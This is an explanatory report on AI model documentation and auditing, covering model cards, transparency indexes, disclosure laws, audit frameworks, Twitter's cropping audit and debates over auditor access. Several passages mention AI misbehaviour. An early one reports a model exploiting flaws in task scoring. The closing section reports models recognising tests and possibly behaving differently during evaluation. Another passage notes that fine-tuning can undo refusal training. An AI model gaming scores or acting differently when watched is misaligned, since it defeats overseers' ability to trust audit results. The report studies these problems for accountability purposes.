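*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documents for five leading models with the original model card. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 covered attacks on the model by several outside organisations, tests of whether it could help with biological weapons or hacking, and tests for deception and flattery. Anthropic's report on Claude 4.5 also covered the model's behaviour as an agent, its attempts to exploit flaws in how tasks are scored, and studies of its internal workings. The original model card covered none of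 these subjects. Meta's documents for Llama 4 gave more space to environmental costs and technical adaptation, and xAI's for Grok 4.1 concentrated on which requests the model refuses and how well it resists attacks.

The greater length has not made the reports easy to compare. Across the five companies' documents and 100 cards from Hugging Face, Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names, including 97 for sections about use. In early September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released new models within about a week. Campsie, Hall and wisdom tried to compare them in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (2026) and found that the companies often ran different tests. Even when two companies used the same benchmark, they might use different versions, tools or settings. OpenAI also described its new model as its "most aligned", a claim that no standard benchmark measures.

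Developers now report some of the original card's contents less often. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers of the most capable models rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks, such as those for fairness and privacy. An auditor may therefore find a detailed account of whether a model could help a hacker but no figures on how it treats job applicants of different races.

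Short model cards still work well for models with one task. In November 2026, OpenAI released a program that detects images of child sexual abuse, with a model card that included test results. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, welcomed the card because online platforms had relied on a few such programs whose makers published almost nothing about their accuracy. Margaret Mitchell, who led the original model card proposal, co-wrote the paper, so it is not a neutral assessment of the format. But the paper is right that a platform can't sensibly decide which images to send to human reviewers without knowing how often the program is wrong.

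### How complete and timely the reports are

The best-known measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers of large general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found an average of about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Five large American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle. The researchers attribute this to companies wanting to avoid a bad score but having little incentive to earn a very good one.

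Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use their models. They published many test results, but often disclosed too little about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Outsiders need this information to judge whether a high score reflects memorised answers, as some scores on the SWE-bench programming tests may have.

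The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, so it appears to have fallen sharply in 2025. Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team added indicators and made several existing ones stricter. The set of companies also changed. In 2024 every company submitted its own report, while in 2025 the team had to compile the information for six of the 13, including Anthropic and xAI. A company that submits a report can disclose information it has never published, which raises its score.

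The evidence of a decline is better for individual disclosures. AI21 Labs, for example, gave figures for computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The scores also describe older models. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the index covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, all of which now have successors.

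A company's rating also depends on what the scorer counts. Mamirov and colleagues rated xAI's documentation among the most complete, at about 80%, although xAI shared last place in the Stanford index. Their scale gives 45% of its weight to safety tests and severe risks, while the index also covers data, computing power and effects on society. They also had AI models do the scoring, using whatever a search tool found. An auditor should look at the individual items, because a developer can score well overall without disclosing the one fact that matters for a particular use.

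Publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee better documentation. Among companies that release weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 on the Stanford index, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

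A report can also arrive too late to help anyone decide whether to use a model. Google, for instance, released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. The widest evidence on timing comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The firm could match published safety results to only 31 of the models, and the results were available by launch for only nine of those models, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests privately. Counting releases also gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship model, so the figures don't show what share of people used an undocumented one.

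### What the law requires developers to publish

The EU's AI Act requires developers to document more than they have to publish. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of new general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, supply it to regulators on request, and give companies that build on them the information they need. Some open-source models are exempt from these duties. The public is entitled only to a summary of the training content.

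The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories must complete a standard documentation form but are only encouraged to publish it. For models that pose "systemic risk", they also write a safety framework and a report on each model for the EU's AI Office. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Signatories must publish summaries of the framework and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

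Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the code scored slightly higher on transparency than those that had not, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. Companies that already published more may have been more willing to sign, so this doesn't show that the code made them more open.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts more emphasis on publication. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Before or when they release such a model, they must publish a report on its intended uses, restrictions on use, languages and types of output. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish its safety framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, including the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Developers can publish the report and the summaries as part of a system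 card. They may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

SB 53 therefore turns some voluntary statements into claims that can expose a developer to penalties. But it focuses on catastrophes and doesn't require error rates by race or gender. Chae and colleagues point out that the compute thresholds in both laws leave out most open models, and a threshold can also miss a capable model that was trained efficiently. A hospital or employer that wants documentation for a smaller model may have to demand it in the purchase contract.

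### Cards written by machine

If developers lack time, a language model could write the card for them. Toma and colleagues removed the cards from their 48 models and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the remaining files and any related papers. They told it to cite a source for every statement and to write "Insufficient information" where it found none.

AI models judged 26 of the 48 new cards to be free of errors. The rest had one to three faulty sections each. Most of the errors were figures, such as dataset sizes or training settings, that did not match the cited source. Others were guesses, such as a language speciality inferred from a model's name. Nobody checked the verdicts by hand, and one of the judges was Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, so the true number of errors may be higher.

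The blank sections are more revealing than the errors. The table shows how many of the 48 cards had nothing in a given section.

| Section | Blank in the developers' cards | Blank in the machine-written cards |
|---|---|---|
| How developers prepared the test data | 36 | 20 |
| How developers prepared the training data | 20 | 7 |
| Decision thresholds | 45 | 33 |
| Results for combined groups | 44 | 41 |
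| Which datasets the model learned from | 3 | 17 |
| Caveats | 3 | 12 |

The program found many technical details that developers had put in a paper or configuration file but left out of the card. It did much worse on training datasets and caveats, probably because some developers had recorded these only in the card that Toma and colleagues removed. It could add almost no results for combined groups, because developers had rarely run those tests.

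Zhang and colleagues tested automatic documentation on 2,541 models and datasets and found that programs that filled in more fields tended to be less faithful to the sources. On ethical questions, drafts by three language models agreed closely, but mainly because the sources contained so little on the subject. Agreement between machine-written drafts is therefore poor evidence that a card is complete.

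Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets because a program that writes the answers afterwards saves time but also spares the creators from having to think about consent, missing groups and possible misuse. A program also can't include uses the developer rejected or unfavourable test results the developer never published.

A sensible approach would be for a program to draft the technical sections, with sources, and for the developer to complete the rest and take responsibility for the whole card. The program should leave a section blank when it lacks the information, because an auditor can ask the developer about a blank section but may not realise that a plausible answer is a guess.

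## Organising an audit: the main framework and what auditors report

Datasheets and model cards help an auditor only if someone collects them, compares them with the system's purpose and acts on what is missing. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, proposed the best-known procedure for doing this inside a company. They wanted each system to be audited before launch by employees who had not built it, because outside audits usually begin after a product has affected people.

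### Five stages of an internal audit

The procedure is known as SMACTR, after its stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. "Artifact" here means any document or record.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the system is for, whom it could harm and which of the company's principles apply | Ethical review of the planned use, social impact assessment |
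| Mapping | Find out who built each part and how, and start listing possible failures | Stakeholder map, interview records, first draft of the failure analysis |
| Artifact collection | Gather the product team's records and note what is missing | Checklist, datasheets, model cards |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail, starting with the failures that matter most | Test results, ethical risk chart |
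| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and recommend changes | Plan for repairs, design history file, summary report |

Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with two invented products: a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and a tool that screens for child abuse.

During scoping, the auditors hardly interact with the system. They read the product team's plans, look at similar products, and consult outside experts and people from groups that the system might harm. The worst outcome for the photo booth seems to be a disappointed customer, but with the screening tool, a missed case could end in a child's death and a false alarm could separate a family.

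In the mapping stage, auditors interview engineers and managers. A choice that makes sense to one team can cause trouble when combined with another team's, and interviews may be the only way to discover this. The auditors also start listing possible failures at this stage. For example, the booth's camera might not respond to some autistic customers, or to people from cultures with different customs about smiling.

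Artifact collection adds detail to this list. The booth's model card includes a warning against treating a smile as a sign of happiness, and the datasheet shows that about 78% of the people in the training photographs are 45 or younger. If a document is missing, the auditors can write it themselves or make the product team write it. Writing it themselves is quicker but makes them less independent, since they then rely on their own account of the system.

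In testing, the auditors choose inputs likely to cause the failures on their list. For the screening tool, they might run profiles of many different families and check whether details that correlate with race or poverty change the score. They then rate each risk as high, mid or low.

At the reflection stage, the auditors and engineers agree on repairs. The company might retrain the booth's model on more varied faces, leave the automatic trigger off unless the customer turns it on, and then approve the product. It might delay or cancel the screening tool. All the records go into a design history file, an idea from medical device regulation, so that someone can later reconstruct who decided what and why.

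### One line of the failure analysis

Safety engineers call the list of possible failures a failure modes and effects analysis. In a common engineering version, a team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for its severity, its likelihood and the difficulty of detecting it before it does harm. The team multiplies the three scores and deals with the highest results first. A line for the photo booth might look like this, with invented scores:

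| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera does not respond to an autistic customer's smile | 3 | 6 | 8 | 144 |

The severity is low because the customer only loses a photograph. Detection is difficult because the booth keeps no picture of a smile it missed, so the company would learn of the problem only from complaints. If the company adds a manual button and counts how often customers press it, the severity might fall to 2 and the difficulty of detection to 3. The priority would then be 36, although the model would be no more accurate.

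Multiplying the scores can also mislead. Suppose the screening tool's failure to flag a child in danger scores 10 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 5 for detection. The total is 100, which is lower than the total for the missed photograph, so a company that ranked both products' failures on one list would address the photograph first. The most severe failures need attention regardless of their total.

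Raji and colleagues' own risk chart avoids this arithmetic by combining only severity and likelihood, without numbers. But it leaves out detectability, which matters in machine learning because a good average result can hide failures that affect a small group.

The framework does not specify which systems a company should audit or how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Raji and colleagues acknowledge both omissions, and warn that internal auditors share their employer's interests, so an audit can turn into reputation management. They also had no results from a real product to report.

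Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, built on the framework and tried their version on two real systems: a program that tags business documents at a large private company, and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They added a set of interview questions for each kind of stakeholder and a scale for rating the work done at each stage of development. The trials and interviews with six experts suggested that the procedure was usable and could find problems specific to each system. This is early evidence, since the researchers were testing their own procedure. They define a "third party" as anyone outside the team that designs, builds and deploys the system, which could include a colleague from another department.

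### Twitter's image-cropping audit

Companies seldom publish first-party audits, but Twitter, now called X, published one in 2021 along with its code. Since 2018 the company had used a model to crop photographs for its timeline. The model gave every part of a picture a saliency score, an estimate of how likely people were to look there first, and the software centred the crop on the highest-scoring point. In September 2020, users posted examples in which the software seemed to favour white faces over Black ones. Others complained that it sometimes centred on women's bodies instead of their heads.

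Twitter had tested the model before launch but had not published the results. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) explains that staff joined two faces from different groups into one image, recorded which face the model favoured, and repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups. They found no racial or gender bias. But with 200 trials, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, so the test could easily have missed a moderate bias.

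Three Twitter employees then ran a much larger test. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, collected 4,073 photographs of celebrities and used the 2,788 that showed Black women, Black men, white women or white men. For each comparison between two of these groups they drew 10,000 random pairs, placed the two photographs side by side and recorded which one contained the highest-scoring point. A model with no preference would choose each group half the time. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gives the main results as differences from 50%, which correspond to these shares:

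| Comparison | Group the model favoured | How often it chose that group |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |

The largest gap was between white women and Black men, where the model chose the woman 63.5% of the time.

Yee and colleagues report a margin of error of 1 point, but this accounts only for the random choice of pairs. The collection had 213 white women, so each of their photographs appeared about 47 times in a set of 10,000 pairs. If the model in effect ranked all the photographs from most to least eye-catching, the margin for new photographs would be about 4.5 points for women and 3 points for men. The 7-point gap among women is therefore convincing, but the 2-point gap among men could be chance.

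The racial gap also depended on putting the photographs side by side. When the team scored each photograph alone and then compared the scores, the preference for white men reversed and the preference for white women shrank, but the preference for women over men remained. Most of the photographs had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out, so contrast may partly explain the gap. Yee and colleagues call this speculative and add that it would not excuse the result. They also note that the software always used the single highest score, so a tiny difference between two faces could decide who stayed in the picture, and everyone who posted that picture would get the same crop.

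The team examined 100 photographs of each gender to investigate the complaint about women's bodies. In each group, at most three crops were centred away from the head, usually on something like the number on a sports shirt. This is somewhat reassuring, but a sample of 100 can't rule out a true rate as high as 8%.

The team recommended giving up this kind of cropping rather than trying to make the model choose each group equally often, because even a perfectly balanced model would take the choice of crop away from the person posting the picture. In May 2021 Twitter began to show photographs of standard proportions uncropped in its phone apps, with an accurate preview before posting. It kept automatic cropping for some other images while it worked on a replacement.

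Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) then offered outsiders cash prizes for showing harms that its staff had missed, and gave entrants the model and code from 30 July to 6 August. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* reports that the winner altered faces to see what raised their scores, and found that the model favoured slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more feminine ones. Other entrants found that it rarely chose people with white hair and that it favoured English text over Arabic in memes. Twitter's own tests had covered only race and gender, so the bounty made up for their narrow scope.

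In *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, Kayser-Bril reports that Twitter received more than 30 entries, and that a member of its ethics team said finding all these biases internally would have taken a year. The five winners shared $7,000, about two weeks' pay for a software engineer, and the other entrants received nothing. Kayser-Bril also objects that cropping was a relatively unimportant feature, which users could already test by posting pictures, and that Twitter had not opened the software that ranks posts or selects advertisements. Both criticisms are fair, although entrants found more kinds of bias in a week than the company had in two rounds of testing.

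A first-party audit programme depends on the continued support of the company's management. Twitter, for example, laid off most of its ethics team in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company.

### What auditors report about their work

Twitter's auditors had full access to the model, permission to publish and managers who acted on the findings. Many auditors lack at least one of these. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock and colleagues (2022) catalogued 438 people at 189 organisations who worked on audits or related matters, interviewed leading figures in the field and ran a survey. Of the 152 survey respondents, 56 had taken part in an audit.

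Auditors' methods varied widely. Only 7% used a standardised framework and set of tools. More than three-quarters checked accuracy, fairness or the quality of training data, but only about half checked whether people could report harm or appeal against a decision. Of 46 auditors, 19 said it was critical to involve the people most at risk, and two provided documents showing they had done so. Confidentiality agreements may explain some of the missing documents.

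Getting companies to act was the most common difficulty. Among 43 auditors, 65% lacked a commitment from the company to fix problems within a set time, and 53% lacked the power to require changes before launch. Four in five had at least once recommended changes that nobody made, though this doesn't show what share of recommendations companies ignore.

Several interviewees blamed the law for companies' reluctance to start an audit. Company lawyers may prefer not to know whether a model discriminates, because a company that finds a problem may have to fix it or answer for it in court.

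No first-party auditor reported lacking necessary data or technical access, but 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors did. First-party auditors had trouble with office politics instead. One who led internal audits at a social media company said the risk and compliance department was the safest place for the team but also the worst, because engineers hated dealing with that department.

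Only seven of 43 auditors linked to any description of their methods, and four to results, even though most supported some disclosure in principle. The survey included 12 first-party, 16 second-party and 11 third-party auditors, mostly in the United States and Europe, so comparisons between these groups are rough. The general complaint that companies don't act on findings is better supported, because it also came up repeatedly in the interviews.

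Auditors also have more tools for some stages of an audit than for others. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) classified 390 tools, from software to written guides, and interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations. Many of the tools helped auditors manage standards or evaluate a system. Only 45, such as incident databases and guides for community groups, helped them discover harms. Tools for communicating results or pressing for changes after an audit were also much less common than tools for evaluation. Practitioners often adapted existing tools or wrote their own.

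A count of tools is a crude measure of what auditors need, because one good incident database could serve thousands of auditors, while dozens of similar fairness programs may add little. The search was also in English and ended in September 2023, so it missed most of the tools built since then for generative models. But the interviews support the main finding that auditors could measure a suspected problem much more easily than they could discover an unexpected one or get a company to fix one.

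### Which audits had consequences

Birhane and colleagues compared what happened after audits by different kinds of organisation.

| Auditor | Consequences on record |
|---|---|
| Academics | Often unclear, with some press coverage and occasional repairs |
| Journalists | Action by regulators, lawsuits and repairs |
| Civil society groups | Successful lawsuits, temporary bans and abandoned systems |
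| Government bodies | Fines and new standards |
| Companies that commission public reports on themselves | Changes in practice and promises of more |
| Law firms | Abandoned systems and disclosed contracts, all from one non-profit firm |
| Consultancies | One precedent for policy, otherwise unknown |

Foxglove, the non-profit firm, brings legal challenges on behalf of people affected by technology. Its cases helped reverse the algorithm that the exam regulator Ofqual used to set A-level grades, and stop one that the UK Home Office used to sort visa applications. Foxglove knew which decision it wanted reversed and could ask a court to reverse it.

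Academic audits rarely make such demands. Among academic studies of products, models or algorithms, only 14% of abstracts contained the word "accountability". The academic audits with the most visible effects, such as Gender Shades, publicly named a company, and journalists, campaigners or regulators then took them up. Dataset audits could also succeed when one owner could act on the findings. For example, researchers withdrew 80 Million Tiny Images, a widely used image collection, after an audit of its contents.

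The audits that had consequences therefore tended to have a named target, a specific demand and the support of someone with power over the target. This combination plausibly works, but the review can't show how often, because it gives no success rate for each type of auditor. Campaigners may choose cases they expect to win, and they publicise their victories, while a consultancy's confidential report could have led to a major repair that nobody outside the client knows about.

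### What generative AI changes

The later stages of the framework carry over to generative models fairly well, while scoping and mapping need the most rethinking. Auditors can still collect documents, including system cards, and they still run tests, though with many more inputs and repeated runs. A company still has to decide whether to launch a product, and it has to record its reasons.

Unlike with the photo booth, auditors can't list everyone a general-purpose chatbot might fail. An audit of a single product is easier to scope, but the possible conversations are still practically unlimited. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) studied audits of AI shopping assistants. Whether an assistant's answer counts as a failure can depend on the item, the marketplace's rules and who is asking. An invented product detail may be harmless in idle conversation but costly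 if someone buys the product because of it.

Park and colleagues tested whether AI could help auditors search more widely for failures. Each of 71 auditors worked both with and without AI agents that suggested things to try, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. With the agents, the share of attempts that produced a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and each auditor tried a wider range of approaches. The auditors were trying to provoke failures, so the higher figure doesn't show how often the assistants being audited would fail shoppers.

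The agents' suggestions also sometimes narrowed what the auditors tried next, and the auditors often accepted the agents' verdicts and draft reports with few changes. Human review of this kind may add little to the AI's own opinion. A company could check for this by having some auditors judge the same conversations without seeing the AI's verdict.

Park and colleagues also showed the results to four responsible AI practitioners, who wanted to know which areas the auditors had covered as well as which failures they had found. A product team that receives 20 reports of bad advice about medicines can't tell whether the assistant is safe on electrical goods or whether nobody asked about them. Auditors of a generative model therefore have to continue scoping throughout the audit and keep a running record of what they have and haven't tried.

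The practitioners also needed to be able to reproduce each failure after a repair. This is harder when a model's answers vary. If a prompt causes a failure one time in ten, there is a 59% chance that five further attempts will all go well even without a repair. It takes 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure again. A repair plan for a generative model should therefore specify how many runs without a failure count as a pass.

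Mapping becomes difficult when a product combines components from several companies. Suppose a hospital uses one company's language model to summarise patient records and another company's program to estimate risk from the summaries. Each might pass its own tests, but if the summary omits a symptom, the risk estimate could be too low. An auditor has to test the two together to find this problem.

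Few published audits examine how the parts of an AI system work together or with their surroundings. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on such audits. About two-thirds of these proposed a method without applying an existing one. Only 29% covered general-purpose, generative or multi-modal systems, and about a quarter discussed involving outside suppliers. Model developers and the companies that built products on their models rarely worked together to trace a problem through the whole system. The search took place in November 2024, so it missed newer audits, which may do better.

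Davis and colleagues describe an ethics audit at the drug company AstraZeneca, where outside partners had supplied training data and models. Relying on these partners limited what the company and its auditors could examine. Suppliers can also disrupt a product after an audit. Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which interrupted service for more than 60 accounts.

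A stakeholder map for a generative product should list every supplier, the version of each component, and who will tell the auditor when a component changes. The company that builds the product can write most of this list, but its auditors usually can't interview the model developer's engineers or inspect the training data unless the developer agrees.

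## What access an auditor needs: arguments and experiments

An auditor who can't interview a model's developers or inspect its training data can often still query the model. Auditors disagree about whether queries are enough. The answer depends partly on mathematics and partly on what the audit is supposed to establish.

### What queries can establish

Testing a model on a finite set of queries shows only how it behaves on those queries. If an auditor sends 3,000 questions to a medical chatbot and gets no dangerous answers, the next answer could still be dangerous. To draw conclusions about untested questions, the auditor needs either a random sample of real use or some knowledge of how the model works.

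If the 3,000 questions were a random sample of what patients had asked, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than one such question in 1,000 gets a dangerous answer. A service that handles a million questions a day might still give hundreds of dangerous answers. The estimate also covers only the kinds of question patients were asking at the time. If the auditor made the questions up, the auditor can't draw even this limited conclusion, because nobody knows how closely those questions resemble what patients ask.

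Knowledge of the model can replace many queries. For example, a screening tool might advance everyone whose test score reaches a threshold, a whole number from 1 to 100. An auditor who knows this rule but not the threshold can find it in at most seven queries by halving the range each time. The auditor then knows the tool's decision for every possible score, whereas someone who didn't know the rule would learn only the decisions for the scores they queried.

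### Keeping an estimate valid after the audit

Companies under audit can also tailor what an auditor sees. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies how to make an audit "manipulation-proof", meaning that its conclusion stays true even if the company later replaces its model, as long as the new model gives the same answers to the auditor's queries.

Their auditor wants to estimate the gap between two groups' selection rates. The auditor knows the applicant population and what family of models the company's model belongs to, but not which member of the family it is. One such family is the linear classifiers, which multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. After each answer, the auditor rules out every model in the family that would have answered differently. The final estimate is manipulation-proof if

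|μ(h) − μ̂| ≤ ε for every remaining model h

where μ(h) is the gap that model h would produce, μ̂ is the auditor's estimate and ε is the largest acceptable error.

Random sampling doesn't guarantee this. Suppose group B contains 200 equally common types of applicant, and the auditor submits a random 100 of them. The tool advances 50, so the auditor estimates a selection rate of 50%, which is probably close to the truth for the current model. But if the family is flexible enough to allow any decisions on the other 100 types, a replacement model could advance anywhere from none to all of them. Group B's selection rate could then be anywhere from 25% to 75% without changing any answer the auditor received.

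Yan and Zhang's auditor instead chooses queries one at a time, always picking the one that leaves the fewest further queries in the worst case. It stops when the remaining models' gaps all lie within 2ε of each other, and reports the midpoint of their range. Yan and Zhang proved that no deterministic method can guarantee the same accuracy with fewer queries in the worst case. Finding the best query can take impractically long, so they also designed a faster, randomized method that needs somewhat more queries.

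Choosing queries carefully can also greatly reduce how many an auditor needs. With random sampling, halving the acceptable error roughly quadruples the number of queries. For some linear classifiers, an auditor who chooses each query based on earlier answers needs only a fixed number of extra queries for each halving.

This approach suits a simple scoring tool whose vendor has disclosed what kind of model it uses. It offers little help with large language models, because they are so flexible that knowing the kind of model rules out almost no answers to prompts the auditor hasn't tried.

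### Checking that the audited model is the one in use

A company could instead prove that it hasn't replaced the model since the audit. At the time of the audit, it would publish a cryptographic commitment, a short string calculated from the model's weights. The string doesn't reveal the weights, but the company can't in practice find other weights that produce the same string. The company would later attach a zero-knowledge proof to each of the deployed model's decisions, which shows mathematically that a model matching the commitment produced that output from that input. A rejected applicant, or someone acting for them, could check the proof without seeing the weights.

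The proof would show that the model was the same one, but not whether it was fair. It would cover the instructions and filters around the model only if the company had committed to those too. If a language model picks its words partly at random, the company could run it repeatedly and keep the answer it preferred, so the commitment also has to fix the source of randomness.

Producing a proof takes far more computation than producing the answer, which is a serious obstacle for large models. A company could instead prove just a sample of its answers, but someone else would have to choose the sample after the company had given the answers.

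### The case for more than queries

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that auditors need access to both the model's internals and information held by its developer. Besides black-box and white-box access, they described grey-box and "outside-the-box" access. Grey-box access provides some internal information, such as the probability that a language model assigned to each possible next word. Outside-the-box access covers training data, source code, documentation, details of how customers use the model, and the results of the developer's own tests.

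White-box access helps auditors find failures. An auditor who has the weights can calculate how a small change to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for an input that makes the model fail. With queries alone, the auditor has to guess or try many inputs. This advantage is reduced for language models, because outsiders can sometimes develop an attack on an openly available model and then use it on a closed one. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed on open models.

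An auditor with white-box access can also train the model further. Developers teach models to withhold dangerous knowledge, but further training on a small number of examples can undo this. A model that refuses every dangerous request in an audit may therefore still be risky if the developer plans to release its weights or let customers retrain it.

The argument for examining a model's internal computations is less convincing. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. If a program that examined the chatbot's computations couldn't detect whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, this would be good evidence that the chatbot didn't pander. But a capable chatbot will almost always retain what the user has just told it. The program would then detect the user's claim, but the auditor still wouldn't know whether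 it affected the answer. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to analyse a large model thoroughly.

Contextual information may be the most useful addition for many audits. If a developer discloses that a narrow group of people labelled the training data, an auditor knows which biases to test for. An auditor who has seen the developer's own results can concentrate on what the developer didn't test.

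### O'Neil's reply

Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms commercially, rejected the paper's criticisms of black-box audits in a post on the mathbabe blog, *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). The table pairs each criticism with her reply.

| Casper and colleagues on query access | O'Neil's reply |
|---|---|
| There are too many possible inputs, so auditors have to guess which ones matter | Auditors should use all the records of how the system treated real people, not invented inputs |
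| Auditors can't test components, such as an output filter, separately | An audit should find out whether something is going wrong, not where |
| A system can pass a fairness test and still reason in a biased way | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a range of tests |
| Explanations based only on inputs and outputs are unreliable | Explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense |
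| The results give little help with repairs | Repairs are a job for engineers, and an auditor paid to make them would have a conflict of interest |

This disagreement is partly about what "black-box access" means. Casper and colleagues use the term for queries alone, while O'Neil also uses companies' historical data, which regulators sometimes compel them to hand over. Casper and colleagues would class much of this as outside-the-box access, and an outsider with an ordinary account has no comparable access.

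O'Neil is right about audits that test whether a system has harmed a group of people the auditor can count. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, used a hospital's records to show that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score. That finding doesn't depend on how the program worked. Likewise, an auditor can use an employer's records to calculate whether a screening tool advanced women less often than men, without seeing the tool's weights.

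But records can't establish how a system will behave under new conditions. After its developers adjusted it, Amsterdam's welfare model treated groups almost equally on old cases, but in a live trial it wrongly flagged some groups more often. "Consistently passes" can only mean that a system has passed so far. Casper and colleagues have the better argument on whether an attacker could defeat a model's safeguards, whether retraining could restore a dangerous ability, and whether a proposed repair fixes the cause of a fault. In the hospital case, the manufacturer could design a repair because it knew that the program predicted cost instead of illness.

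They are also right that some people need reasons for a decision as well as statistics about the system. European law may entitle someone harmed by an automated decision to an explanation, and showing that the system treats groups equally on average doesn't provide one. O'Neil's distrust of explanations is still a useful warning, because a language model's explanation of its decision may not match how it reached that decision.

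*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes the middle position that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit and that some audits need more. Queries provide evidence about the actual system, and an auditor can run them before it has harmed anyone, whereas past decisions exist only after people have used it. A sensible rule would be to choose the audit question first and then demand the access it requires. The auditor's report should state what access the company gave, because finding no problem is much weaker evidence after a week of queries than after an inspection of the weights and training records.

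### Poor data and too many documents

More access helps only if the auditor can use it. In simulated audits, Zaccour and colleagues found that individual records can mislead auditors when the data holder has altered them to protect privacy.

An accurate summary may therefore be better than damaged individual records. A company can add a little random noise to a table of correct and incorrect decisions, which protects individuals and usually barely changes the totals. But the auditor can't check how the company produced the table or use it to answer new questions. Barenstein found the mistake in ProPublica's COMPAS data only because the newsroom had published individual records. An auditor with legal power to see confidential data should usually ask for the original records and protect them by other means.

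Documents can also overwhelm an auditor. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, says that auditors mainly need access to people. He thinks an auditor with a million documents can achieve as little as one with none. Staff can point out which documents matter and explain decisions that nobody wrote down. Auditors still need the other evidence to check what staff tell them.

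Companies object that auditors could leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues suggest several safeguards. Auditors could run their tests through an interface that lets them analyse the model without copying the weights, or develop tests on a mock version for the company to run on the real one. They could also work in a secure room on the company's premises, much as international nuclear inspectors visit facilities, and sign confidentiality agreements. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it. For example, an interface that reveals too much about the model's internal calculations could allow someone to reconstruct the weights.

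### When the model recognises a test

All these arguments depend on a system behaving the same way in an audit as in ordinary use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* counts this consistency as a strength of black-box audits, whose results it calls "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. The assumption is reasonable for a simple scoring program, which gives the same score to the same inputs whoever submits them. But a language model may detect signs that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently, so the assumption is not safe for language models.

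In a test of whether Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would flatter a user's political opinions, the model correctly guessed that it was being tested and asked the evaluators to be honest about it (Fortune, 2025). The evaluators admitted that the test was "somewhat clumsy", so the model might not have noticed a more realistic one.

Newer models much more often consider whether they are being evaluated. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

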